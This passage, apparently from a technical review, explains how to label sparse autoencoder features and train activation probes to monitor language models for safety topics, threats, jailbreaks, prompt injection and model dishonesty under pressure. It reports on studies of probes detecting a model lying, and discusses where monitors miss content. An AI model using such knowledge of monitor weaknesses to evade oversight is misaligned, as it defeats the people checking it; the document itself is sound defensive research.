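If 100 of 10,000 texts have the label, and a feature fires on 80 of those and on 20 others, precision and recall are both 0.80, so ordinary F1 is 0.80. The prevalence is 0.01, which makes the weight on false positives $(0.999 \times 0.01)/(0.001 \times 0.99)$, or about 10.1. The 20 false positives therefore count as 202, and calibrated F1 is $160/(160+202+20)$, or about 0.42. This is the F1 the feature would have if only 10 of the 10,000 texts had the label, because it would then fire on 8 of them and produce about 20 false positives.

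The calibration can change which feature scores highest. A narrower feature that fires on 50 of the 100 labelled texts and on only one other text has an ordinary F1 of 0.66, which is below the first feature's, but its calibrated F1 of 0.62 is well above the first feature's. This is probably the right preference for rare dangers, since users would soon ignore a monitor that raised 20 false alarms for every 8 real cases.

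Jørgensen and Hansen chose such a low $\pi_0$ for a different reason. People often leave secondary topics out of their tags. A post about PhD applications might mention Europe without having a "Europe" tag, and a Europe feature that correctly fires on it would be counted as a false positive. A heavy penalty on false positives favours a higher threshold, at which only posts that dwell on Europe count. This reason would not apply to expert labels that covered every topic in a text.

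Recording the share of active tokens suits posts that stay on one topic throughout, but it would suit safety work less well. The lowest threshold is 5%, so a feature must be active on more than 30 tokens of a 600-token message to count. A feature that fires only on one threatening sentence at the end would not qualify. Taking the strongest activation anywhere in the text, as Wu and colleagues did, would catch it but would also count stray activations.

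It is also unclear how much the calibration helped. Ordinary F1 did poorly in early trials and well in a later one, and Jørgensen and Hansen suspect the improvement came from raising the minimum number of occurrences from 20 to 50. For anyone with a small labelling budget, the higher minimum may be more useful than the calibration.

### Steering as a test of a label

A good score shows that a feature and a label occur together in one dataset. To test whether the feature stands for the label, Jørgensen and Hansen fixed it at a high value while Gemma answered 20 everyday instructions, and checked whether the topic appeared in the answers. With the "dinosaur" feature set high, Gemma suggested "Dino Academy" and "Mesozoic Mayhem" as names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school.

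GPT-4o rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the topic, using the procedure from AxBench. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. On this scale, Wu and colleagues had reported about 1.07 for telling Gemma 2 9B to include the topic, about 0.6 for LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights), and under 0.2 for SAE features.

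With labels from several of the forums, Jørgensen and Hansen got steering scores about equal to the LoRA figure. These scores were clearly higher than those for 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, but lower than those for prompting. When only the rating for including the topic was considered, steering came close to prompting.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the new labels, because the pipeline keeps only its 50 best pairings, while the Neuronpedia features were chosen at random. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected features their old Neuronpedia labels, those features still steered better than random ones, so part of the gain comes from choosing good features rather than from better labels. The LoRA figure comes from other layers and concepts, and one-word tags seem to be easier targets, since prompting also scored higher with them. The method failed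 on Llama 3.1 8B, the only other model they tried, which they could not steer well with its own set of SAEs.

Still, some of these results come from data that played no part in designing the pipeline. Jørgensen and Hansen adjusted its settings using steering results from only seven forums and one layer. The method also worked on the other four forums and the second layer, which are a fairer test, though results varied somewhat between forums.

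It is harder to explain why Wu and colleagues, who also chose features with labelled texts, got no benefit for steering. The features they chose were better detectors, but their steering scores averaged 0.157, against 0.165 for the features they replaced. One likely reason is that AxBench requires a feature for every concept, whereas a pipeline that keeps 50 pairings can skip any tag that has no good match.

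Another reason is that one feature often detects a concept while a different one produces it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma models and measured both roles. To measure detection, they took the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most and checked how many of the tokens that activate the feature were among them. To measure production, they amplified the feature once, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the promoted tokens became. Jørgensen and Hansen use this "output score" in step 5. Few features scored high on both measures. Features that detect concepts were mostly in the early layers, and features that drive the output were mostly in the late ones.

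One early feature fires on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues turned it up strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing a phrase that began with "primary". The label "the word primary" correctly describes what activates this feature, but the feature would fail a steering test. Passing a steering test is therefore good evidence for a label, but failing one is weak evidence against it, particularly if the team plans to use the feature only for monitoring.

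The judge, GPT-4o, can also make mistakes. A feature labelled as ornithology turned a biography of Walt Disney into the story of a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows, but GPT-4o scored it 0 on whether it included the topic. It also gave 0 to a "Spain" feature that made Gemma write a code comment in Spanish. A person who read a few of the answers would have caught both errors.

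### Contrastive pairs for safety topics

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used labelled texts to look for SAE features related to the safety topics of pornography, politics, violence and terror. They trained the SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. Their labelled set was 10,000 contrastive pairs. To make each pair, they took a text that contained a concept and had a language model rewrite it without the concept, keeping the wording, meaning and structure as close as possible to the original.

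A feature passes Weng and colleagues' filter if more than three quarters of the texts on which it fires are originals (precision above 0.75) and it fires on more than a fifth of all the originals (recall above 0.2). With 100 pairs about violence, a feature that fires on 30 originals and 8 rewrites passes, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.30. A feature that fires on 90 originals and 40 rewrites fails, because its precision is only 0.69. They set the recall threshold low because they expect a typical feature to cover one part of a broad concept, such as insults or stabbings, and a higher threshold would exclude such features.

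The precision figure applies to a set in which half the texts contain the concept. If the feature that passed also fired on 8% of ordinary texts, and one ordinary text in 1,000 were violent, only about one alarm in 270 would be correct. Most ordinary texts are much further from violence than the rewrites are, so the real precision should be higher, but the pairs are not enough to calculate it.

The quality of the rewrites also matters, and the published examples are uneven. In one original, a man stabs two massage workers and takes a hostage, and police shoot him dead. In the rewrite, he has a "physical altercation" with the workers and takes a hostage, and police injure him. Most people would call both versions violent, so a feature for violence in general would fire on both and lose precision, while a feature for the word "stab" would pass. In an example about terrorism, the rewrite replaces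 "terrorist organizations" with "enemy forces" but keeps the name of the game it describes, "Terror Attack". An expert would probably improve the results more by spending an afternoon checking a sample of the pairs than by spending it reading features.

The filter and the explanations that followed produced a database of 1,758 features from five layers. The number of safety features found depends heavily on the SAE. At one layer, an SAE with 200 features active at a time yielded 1,160, one with 20 active yielded 366, and one with 2,000 active yielded none. A team that finds no feature for its concept should try another SAE before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

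DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the explanations. Weng and colleagues scored them by simulation, and the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the SAE. This is modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. A feature can therefore reliably indicate violent text even when nobody has a good description of what it responds to.

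Weng and colleagues tried steering on two features. Turning up a profanity feature raised the share of unsafe answers to abusive English prompts from 0% to 84%, while the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 49.8% to 43.7%. This result is fairly convincing. Turning up a pornography feature raised the share of unsafe answers from 22% to 74%, but the MMLU score fell to 27.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model damaged that badly might stop refusing for reasons unrelated to pornography. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that these trials fall well short of validating the whole set.

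### Ranking by difference, then asking a model

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. The study's data came from about 102,000 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt and the better one labelled. The two answers differed mostly in safety. For example, one might refuse a harmful request while the other helped with it.

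For each feature $i$, they added up its activation over the preferred answers ($h_i^+$) and over the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), counting only the last token of each sentence. The score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40 if $C$ is 100. One with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 0.02. This keeps features with a handful of activations from topping the list by luck, but it also pushes down rare features, and some of the most dangerous topics are rare.

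Two answers to the same prompt can differ in many ways besides safety. If the preferred answers are longer, a feature for any common kind of sentence will have a larger total over them. So Shi and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the top-ranked features from 1 to 5, and kept only those rated 5, which left 32 of the 16,384 features.

The second step is necessary. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) also chose features by comparing harmful with harmless responses, using a different score. Only four of the ten features examined fired strongly on text with any safety-relevant content. The other six seemed to affect the surrounding conversation.

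To check GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues had people rate 500 random features from the same passages. Over 80% of their ratings matched GPT-4o's, and none differed by more than two points. But agreement on the rating doesn't show that the explanation is right. The top-ranked feature, which GPT-4o rated 5, is explained as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score is +0.59, so its total activation was more than 3.8 times as high in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. It would be strange for the safer answers to promote more harm. The feature may fire when an answer mentions a harm in order to refuse or condemn it, in which case the rating is fair but the explanation is close to backwards. An annotator who saw that the score was positive would want to check this before using the feature to detect harmful content.

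### Where language models replaced experts

None of these studies used specialists in weapons, violence or fraud to label the texts or the features.

| Study | Source of the text labels | Judge of the features | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini wrote texts to order | A language model rated steered answers | No check of the text labels reported |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Forum users' own tags | GPT-4o rated steered answers | Students rated some answers in a small trial |
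| Weng and colleagues | A language model rewrote texts without the concept | DeepSeek-R1 explained features | Contractors labelled activations for 200 features |
| Shi and colleagues | Existing preference datasets | GPT-4o rated safety relevance | Annotators rated 500 features |

Forum users are in a sense experts on their own posts, and a wrong tag on a baseball question does little harm. Labelling errors matter more on safety topics. If a language model cannot distinguish pesticide chemistry from weapons chemistry, it will make the same mistake in the texts it writes, the pairs it edits and the features it rates, so the steps will seem to confirm each other.

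Adding an expert takes the least effort at the beginning of the process. Once the texts have labels, ranking the features takes no human time, so the expert can focus entirely on choosing difficult texts and labelling them correctly.

### How small the set can be

With very few texts, some features will fit the labels by chance. Suppose there are 5 texts with the concept and 5 without, and every feature fires on each text with probability one half, independently of the label and of the other texts. The chance that a given feature fires on all 5 texts with the concept and none of the others is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Among 16,384 features, about 16 would separate the texts perfectly despite being unrelated to the concept. With 10 texts of each kind, the chance falls to about 1 in a million, and the expected number of such features falls to 0.016.

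Real features rarely fire on half of all texts, so a perfect match by chance is less likely. They also rarely cover a whole concept, so a team has to accept partial matches, which are more likely to happen by chance. The last column below assumes that features fire on a tenth of texts and that the team accepts any feature that fires on at least 60% of the texts with the concept and on none of the others.

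| Texts with and without the concept | Perfect matches by chance | Partial matches by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 16 | 83 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.016 | 0.8 |
| 20 and 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |

The number of features that separate the texts by chance grows in proportion to the total number of features. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, and under the first assumption about 32 of them would perfectly separate 10 texts of one kind from 10 of the other by chance. Even then, 20 texts of each kind would be plenty, and an expert can label 40 texts in a morning. A concept with many varieties needs more, because 20 texts about violence may include only one about strangulation. A reasonable target lies between the minimum of 50 occurrences that Jørgensen and Hansen used and the 72 texts of each kind in AxBench.

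Adding more texts doesn't fix confounding, where the two groups differ in something besides the concept. If all the violent texts come from crime reports and all the others from recipe sites, a feature for news writing will separate them perfectly, even with 10,000 of each. The calculation above assumed that features fire independently of the label, so it doesn't cover the news feature.

Contrastive pairs help when there are few labelled texts, because a feature that responds to news writing, for example, fires on both texts of a pair and drops out of the comparison. *SafetyPairs* (2025) used the same idea for images. Adding edited counterparts of unsafe images improved classifiers trained on 2 to 32 images per class, since accidental differences do the most damage in small training sets.

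Pairs can introduce a confound. In Safe-SAIL, the text with the concept is always the original and the text without it is always a language model's rewrite, so a feature could pass or fail only because it responds to machine-written prose or to its absence. A simple remedy is to make half of the pairs by starting from harmless texts and having the model add the concept. Another is to have the model paraphrase both texts.

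Steering can expose confounds that remain in the texts, because it tests the feature outside the dataset that suggested the label. Jørgensen and Hansen tested a feature labelled "equipment", a label that probably came from the sports forum. When they turned the feature up and gave Gemma an instruction about making holidays more eco-friendly, its list began with advice to wear the shoes you have, get new laces and buy from sustainable brands. GPT-4o scored this 0 for including equipment, and this time the score may have been right. The feature is probably about footwear, a common subject of questions about sports equipment.

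## Training a probe on few labelled texts to label many more

The labelled texts that pick out a feature can also train a probe. A probe uses the model's whole activation, so no single feature has to match the concept. Scoring a new text takes almost no compute, so a probe trained on a few hundred expert labels can label a million texts. The larger set can train a monitor and help find features. If the seed set (the texts an expert labels by hand) has too few examples of some variety of the concept, a probe can find more of them in a large collection, which gives the team enough texts to rank features for that variety.

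### How a probe learns from few labels

Most probes are logistic regressions. The probe takes the activation $x$ of a text, often at the last token of one layer, and computes the probability $p$ that the text contains the concept:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The list $w$ has one weight for each entry of $x$, or 3,584 weights for Gemma 2 9B, and $b$ is a constant. If $w\cdot x+b$ is 0, the probability is 0.5. At 3 it is 0.95, and at −3 it is 0.05. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

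$$-\sum_i c_i\left[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the expert found the concept in text $i$ and 0 if not. The sum punishes confident mistakes. A threat that the probe scores at 0.9 adds about 0.1, while one that it scores at 0.01 adds 4.6. The factor $c_i$ lets some texts count for more than others. The last term matters most when labels are few. With 200 texts and 3,584 weights, infinitely many choices of $w$ will usually fit the labels perfectly, and the penalty favours small weights, which are less likely to exploit accidents of those 200 texts.

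A few hundred labels can be enough to train a probe because the model has already learned most of what the probe needs. A classifier trained from scratch would have to learn from 200 posts that "you'll regret this" and "I know where you live" have something in common, whereas a probe only has to find a direction along which the model's activations already separate threats from other text. If no such direction exists, more labels won't help much.

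A model's activations can hold information that the model fails to use in its answers. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used three datasets of paired answers, with one answer in each pair labelled "preferred". When asked to pick the preferred answer, Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, did no better than chance on all three. A linear probe on its activations, trained on 500 labelled pairs, picked correctly 58%, 62% and 75% of the time. With larger models, asking directly can work better than a probe. Gemma 3 4B got 85% right on the easiest dataset when asked directly, while its probe got a little under 80%, so it's worth asking the model before training a probe.

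### The labelling loop

A team can extend a seed set in rounds:

1. Train a probe on the seed set.
2. Score every unlabelled text.
3. Accept scores close to 0 or 1 as labels, and send some of the doubtful texts to an expert.
4. Retrain on the manual labels and the accepted ones, and repeat until the error on a separate set of manual labels stops falling.

The labels the probe assigns are called propagated labels, and the team should store them separately from the manual ones. They mostly reflect what the probe has already learned, so retraining on them can reinforce its mistakes. The team can correct these mistakes with the expert's labels for texts on which the probe is uncertain.

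Step 3 can produce many false positives when the concept is rare. Seed sets usually have about as many texts with the concept as without it, so the probe's probabilities are too high for collections where the concept is rarer. Suppose the probabilities are accurate for a balanced set, and one forum post in 1,000 is a threat. A score of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 in the balanced set but only 49 to 999 on the forum, so a post with that score is a threat about 5% of the time. Adding $\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$ to $b$, where $\pi$ is the prevalence, corrects the probabilities. After this correction, hardly any posts can be confidently labelled as threats, so an expert has to check the top-scoring ones, but the confident negatives are safe to accept.

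Galatolo and Beloucif tested only the first half of this loop. They trained one probe and accepted all of its labels, without retraining it or consulting anyone. They also tried keeping only the high-confidence labels, but this barely improved label quality and shrank the dataset.

### How many labels a probe needs

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how probes improve with more labels and larger models. They trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labels. They report the probe error, $E = 1-\text{AUROC}$, which is the chance that the probe scores a random text without the concept above a random text with it. This error is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe.

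Public safety datasets turned out to be too easy for this purpose. On seven of the 14 that Wu and Wei compared, a probe with 32 labels already had an error of 0.10 or less, and on all 14 a classifier that only counted words did clearly better than chance. They therefore built six datasets from contrastive pairs:

| Dataset | What the probe must tell apart | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | True and false statements of fact | Lookup in a public database |
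| Sycophancy | An assistant agreeing with a false or a true claim | The same facts |
| Policy violation | Content shown with a rule it breaks or a rule it does not | Human votes, listed categories and language models |
| General harm | A harmful request and a harmless one in similar words | Claude wrote both sides |
| Jailbreak | The same requests inside a jailbreak template or a cipher | As for general harm |
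| Prompt injection | The same requests inside an e-mail, web page or tool output | As for general harm |

In one general harm pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one is about "stage money" notes. No specialist labelled any of the data for the study. Policy violation is the only dataset with human judgements, and those cover less than half of it. An automatic check flagged 5% of the general harm pairs as doubtful, but Wu and Wei kept them. Giveaway words were hard to keep out, even though the software tracked them during writing. Out of about 520,000 pairs, 13,896 more had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one. A round of edits roughly halved that excess.

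With a million labels, the error falls as a power of the model's size $N$, in billions of parameters:

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For the Qwen2.5 models on Truth, $A$ is 0.147 and $\alpha$ is 0.216, so doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest. In the other four model families, doubling model size multiplies the error by between 0.76 and 0.93.

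With $D$ labels, the error starts at 0.5 and falls towards this floor:

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5-E(N)\bigr)\frac{B}{B+D\sqrt{N}}$$

The probe's error is halfway to its floor when $D = B/\sqrt{N}$, where $D$ is the number of labels and $N$ is the model's parameter count in billions. On Truth, $B$ is 3,427. For the 7B model, which has 7.6 billion parameters, the floor is about 0.095 and the halfway point is about 1,240 labels. The formula gives an error of 0.47 with 100 labels, 0.32 with 1,000 and 0.14 with 10,000. Well past the halfway point, doubling the labels roughly halves the error above the floor, but more labels can't bring the error below the floor.

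The constants differ a lot between tasks. The last four columns show how many labels the Qwen2.5 models actually needed to reach an error of 0.20 or 0.10:

| Task | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | 0.20 with 7B | 0.20 with 72B | 0.10 with 7B | 0.10 with 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 96 | 32 or fewer | 920 | 120 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.189 | 111 | 250 | 34 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
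| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.411 | 1,326 | 870 | 280 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.162 | 2,388 | 2,600 | 1,100 | 220,000 | 88,000 |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 5,000 | 540 | Not reached | 20,000 |
| Truth | 0.147 | 0.216 | 3,427 | 6,200 | 480 | Not reached | 2,900 |

With 500 labels, the probe's error falls below 0.20 on two tasks with the 7B model and on four with the 72B model. This suggests that a team limited mainly by expert time could train its probe on the largest model it can run, use the probe to label more texts, and then use those texts to find features in a smaller model. In one example from Wu and Wei, reaching an error of 0.13 on Truth should take 14,900 labels with a 7B model or 7,230 with a 14B model. They define cost as parameters times labels, which makes the two options almost equal. But if an expert has to write every label, the larger model cuts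 the expert's work by about half.

Extra labels help least on policy violation, the task most like applying a rubric. Wu and Wei suspect that its labels are noisier, which is plausible given how they built the dataset. In its largest source, any category missing from an item's list counts as a rule that the item does not break, even if somebody forgot to list it. Such errors in the test labels would keep even a perfect probe from reaching an error of 0.

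The probe in the table reads every layer and scores every token. A logistic regression on the last token needs fewer labels to learn. On Truth with the 7B model, it reaches its halfway point after about 100 labels, compared with 2,100 for the larger probe. The larger probe overtakes it once there are enough labels, about 9,100 for the 32B model. The logistic regression is therefore the better choice for a small seed set.

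Wu and Wei also tested whether the laws, fitted on small models, predict the error of the next larger model. With a million labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02. Across all label counts, only 47% were, so the laws are less dependable for the small numbers of labels that experts can provide.

A probe with an error of 0.10 can help an expert find harmful texts even though it is too inaccurate to label them well. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with that error that flags 1% of harmless texts catches only 30% of harmful ones. Among 10,000 texts with 100 harmful ones, it would flag 30 harmful texts and 99 harmless ones. These would be poor labels, but an expert who read the 129 flagged texts would find 30 harmful ones, compared with about one in 129 texts chosen at random.

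### A handful of positive examples

Seed sets for rare behaviour are usually unbalanced. A team might have three confirmed cases of a model lying and thousands of ordinary transcripts. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on all the ordinary transcripts or only on as many as there are positive examples.

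The spam task used the Enron collection of e-mails, with 1,750 negatives and activations from Gemma 2 9B. The Enron probes were also tested on text-message spam. The honesty task used Llama 3.3 70B and 340 negatives. The model first answers a neutral question, such as when builders completed the Eiffel Tower, and then faces pressure to give a wrong answer. A positive is a dishonest answer to a question that the model had earlier answered correctly, so the task concerns the model's own behaviour and not just text about lying.

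The table shows the change from using all the negatives, averaged over the five best types of probe. Recall is the share of positives the probe catches when it flags 1% of negatives.

| Task | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| E-mail spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
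| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The extra negatives help most when positives are scarcest, and the benefit does not clearly carry over to a new kind of text. The spam task was also easier than real monitoring because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only e-mails that Gemma classified correctly when prompted.

The linear probes were trained with weights $c_i$ that made positives and negatives count equally in total. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive then carries 10% of the weight and each negative about 0.03%. This suits a team with little expert time. If one ordinary text in 1,000 is actually a positive, the one or two hidden among the negatives hardly matter. A single wrong positive, however, carries a fifth of the positives' weight, so the expert should check the positives first.

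Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real e-mails. Performance generally fell when they increased the positives to 10 or 20 times the original number, especially when they started with very few real examples. Their script rejected exact duplicates, but they found that some of the generated e-mails were still very similar. A probe trained on ten versions of one lottery scam learns mostly to detect lottery scams. Probes that compare a text with the average positive did much worse, probably because the near-duplicates shifted that average, while probes on SAE features kept improving.

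### From 500 labels to 50,000

Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs of answers, then used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs, marking the higher-scoring answer in each as preferred. They fine-tuned models on these labels and used another language model to compare the results with those of models trained on the original labels.

On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the probe agreed with the original labels 58% to 62% of the time. By that standard, about 20,000 of the probe's 50,000 labels were wrong. Galatolo and Beloucif point out that human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time on this dataset, and they treat this as a ceiling, but a probe could exceed it. If two annotators are each right 75% of the time, independently, they agree about 63% of the time, but a perfect probe would agree with either of them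 75% of the time.

Even labels this noisy were useful. With DPO, the most common fine-tuning method in the study, models trained on the probe's labels beat models trained on random labels in 13 of 15 comparisons. On HH-RLHF, four of the five models tested did better when trained on the probe's labels than when trained directly on the 500 original pairs. Models trained on the probe's labels did worse than models trained on the full 50,000 original labels in all 15 comparisons. The probe's labels were about as useful as somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels, roughly two to five times the 500 the probe needed.

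The study's most impressive results come from another fine-tuning method, IPO. Models trained this way on the probe's labels often outperformed models trained on all 50,000 original labels. But these results are hard to attribute to the labels, because IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in 12 of 15 comparisons, including all five on the dataset where the probe was most accurate.

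The probe only had to compare two answers to the same prompt, which is easier than most safety labelling. A safety team usually has one text and needs to know whether it contains a threat. When the probe had to classify a single answer, its accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points lower.

Whether the model is pretrained or fine-tuned can also matter. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, preferred and rejected answers were further apart in the activations of a pretrained Llama model than in those of its fine-tuned version. Wu and Wei found the opposite on Truth, where fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models had lower probe error than the pretrained ones at every size. If a team has both versions, it is worth testing both.

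### Probes on SAE features

An SAE has already split the activations into units that often resemble concepts, so a probe on SAE features might need fewer labels than one on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, addresses in Manhattan and ungrammatical sentences, and most were unrelated to safety.

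Their SAE probes were logistic regressions fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two labelled groups. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network on the raw activations. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and the difference shows how much SAE probes add for someone who can already use the other methods.

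They added nothing on average. This held for every training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples, and for every share of positives from 5% to 95%. The selection procedure chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but the choice did not pay off overall. To test wrong labels, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Flipped labels would also have corrupted the validation data, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE probe had no advantage. (With half the labels flipped, the labels contain no information and no method can win.)

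SAE probes also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature separated English sentences that mention a living room from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but it scored only 0.64 on French translations and never fired on the French phrase. An annotator who saw only English text would reasonably have labelled it "living rooms".

Some earlier successes of SAE probes may be due to weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes performed better on safety-relevant datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues note that that study compared them only with single-token probes.

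For a team that knows its concept and has labelled texts, this is a strong reason to train an ordinary probe. It is weaker evidence against labelling features for other purposes, such as checking the texts. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature fired on sentences that were labelled grammatical but often were not. By a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was right more often than a probe on 128 features, which did better than an ordinary probe. This may be because a single feature has almost nothing to fit, so it can't learn the errors in the labels. However, ordinary logistic regression also found many of the mislabelled sentences, and the language models' votes are not expert labels.

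In another dataset, the best feature for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing fired mostly on full stops. This led the researchers to discover that the machine-written texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The advantage of using features was convenience, since they already had descriptions.

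Language models wrote those descriptions, and some were wrong. One feature picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues did not test whether labels from experts would be more useful. They also started every task with a known category and labelled examples, so their results don't show how well labelled features help a team that is still looking for its categories.

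## Extending labels from inspected features to the rest

A team that is still looking for its categories has to label features directly, then use an algorithm to extend those labels to the features that no expert inspects. Such algorithms rely on features with similar profiles sharing a label. A profile is a list of numbers that a program can compute for every feature, such as the direction the feature adds to the activations. Whether features with similar profiles do share a label depends on the kind of label as well as the profile. Two features with nearly the same direction probably concern the same subject, but one may have a good explanation and the other a bad one.

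### What makes two features similar

| Profile | Two features are close if | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | They add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction | Separates features with related meanings |
| Explanation embedding | Their explanations mean similar things | Repeats errors in the explanations |
| Co-firing | They tend to fire in the same passages | Joins topics that merely appear together |
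| Score statistics | Their explanations get similar detection and fuzzing scores | Joins features on unrelated subjects |

(An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a language model, that places sentences with similar meanings close together.)

Researchers usually compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched features between two SAEs trained on the same data. Matched features with a similarity above 0.7 tended to fire in similar contexts and have similar explanations, while poorly matched features were usually unrelated. A team that retrains its SAE may therefore be able to reuse some labels. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) advises against comparing encoder directions, because features with similar encoders can fire similarly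 without sharing a meaning.

Low similarity is much weaker evidence that two features differ. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a study of machine-written explanations, lists one feature for "lessons learned" and another for "lessons" with a similarity of 0.090. The similarity between "accessing information or services" and "more information" is 0.002, no higher than is typical for two random directions. A method that relied on direction alone would not extend a label from one of these features to the other.

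*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) tested whether features that fire together also have similar directions. The researchers grouped about 16,000 features of Gemma 2 2B by which ones fired in the same 256-token blocks, over 50,000 documents. A classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction far better than chance. But the groups were very broad. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English text, so features for threats and for baseball would probably share a group.

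In some models, the two profiles barely match. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models trained on single-cell data and found coherent groups of features that fired together, but features in the same group had directions hardly more similar than those of features in different groups.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that features may fire together either because they represent parts of one concept or because their concepts often appear in the same texts. For example, features for weapons and for refusal would often fire together because chat models refuse many requests about weapons, but the two features need different labels.

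Explanation embeddings are unreliable when the explanations are wrong. The feature that Li and colleagues found with an explanation about pedicures would be embedded near cosmetics features and given their label. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) instead uses a language model to decide from the explanation alone whether a feature is related to safety. Its prompt lists topics such as violence, deception, privacy leaks and refusals. This is a better rubric than Li and colleagues' prompt, which leaves "safety-related" undefined, but it can't correct a wrong explanation.

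### Label propagation

Label propagation treats the features as points in a network. Each pair of similar features has a link, with a weight $w_{ij}$ that grows with their similarity. Labelled features have a fixed value, such as 1 for "relevant" and 0 for "not relevant". In the version that Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003) proposed in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, every other feature takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values:

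$$f(i) = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,f(j)}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

*Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), a review of such methods, describes how a program can find these values by updating them repeatedly while holding the given labels fixed. Suppose five features, A to E, form a chain with equally strong links. An expert has labelled A as 1 and E as 0, and the others start at 0.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
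|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Final | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the last row, each middle value is the average of the values on either side. Each value is also the probability that a walker who starts at that point and moves at random along the links reaches A before E, which is 75% for B.

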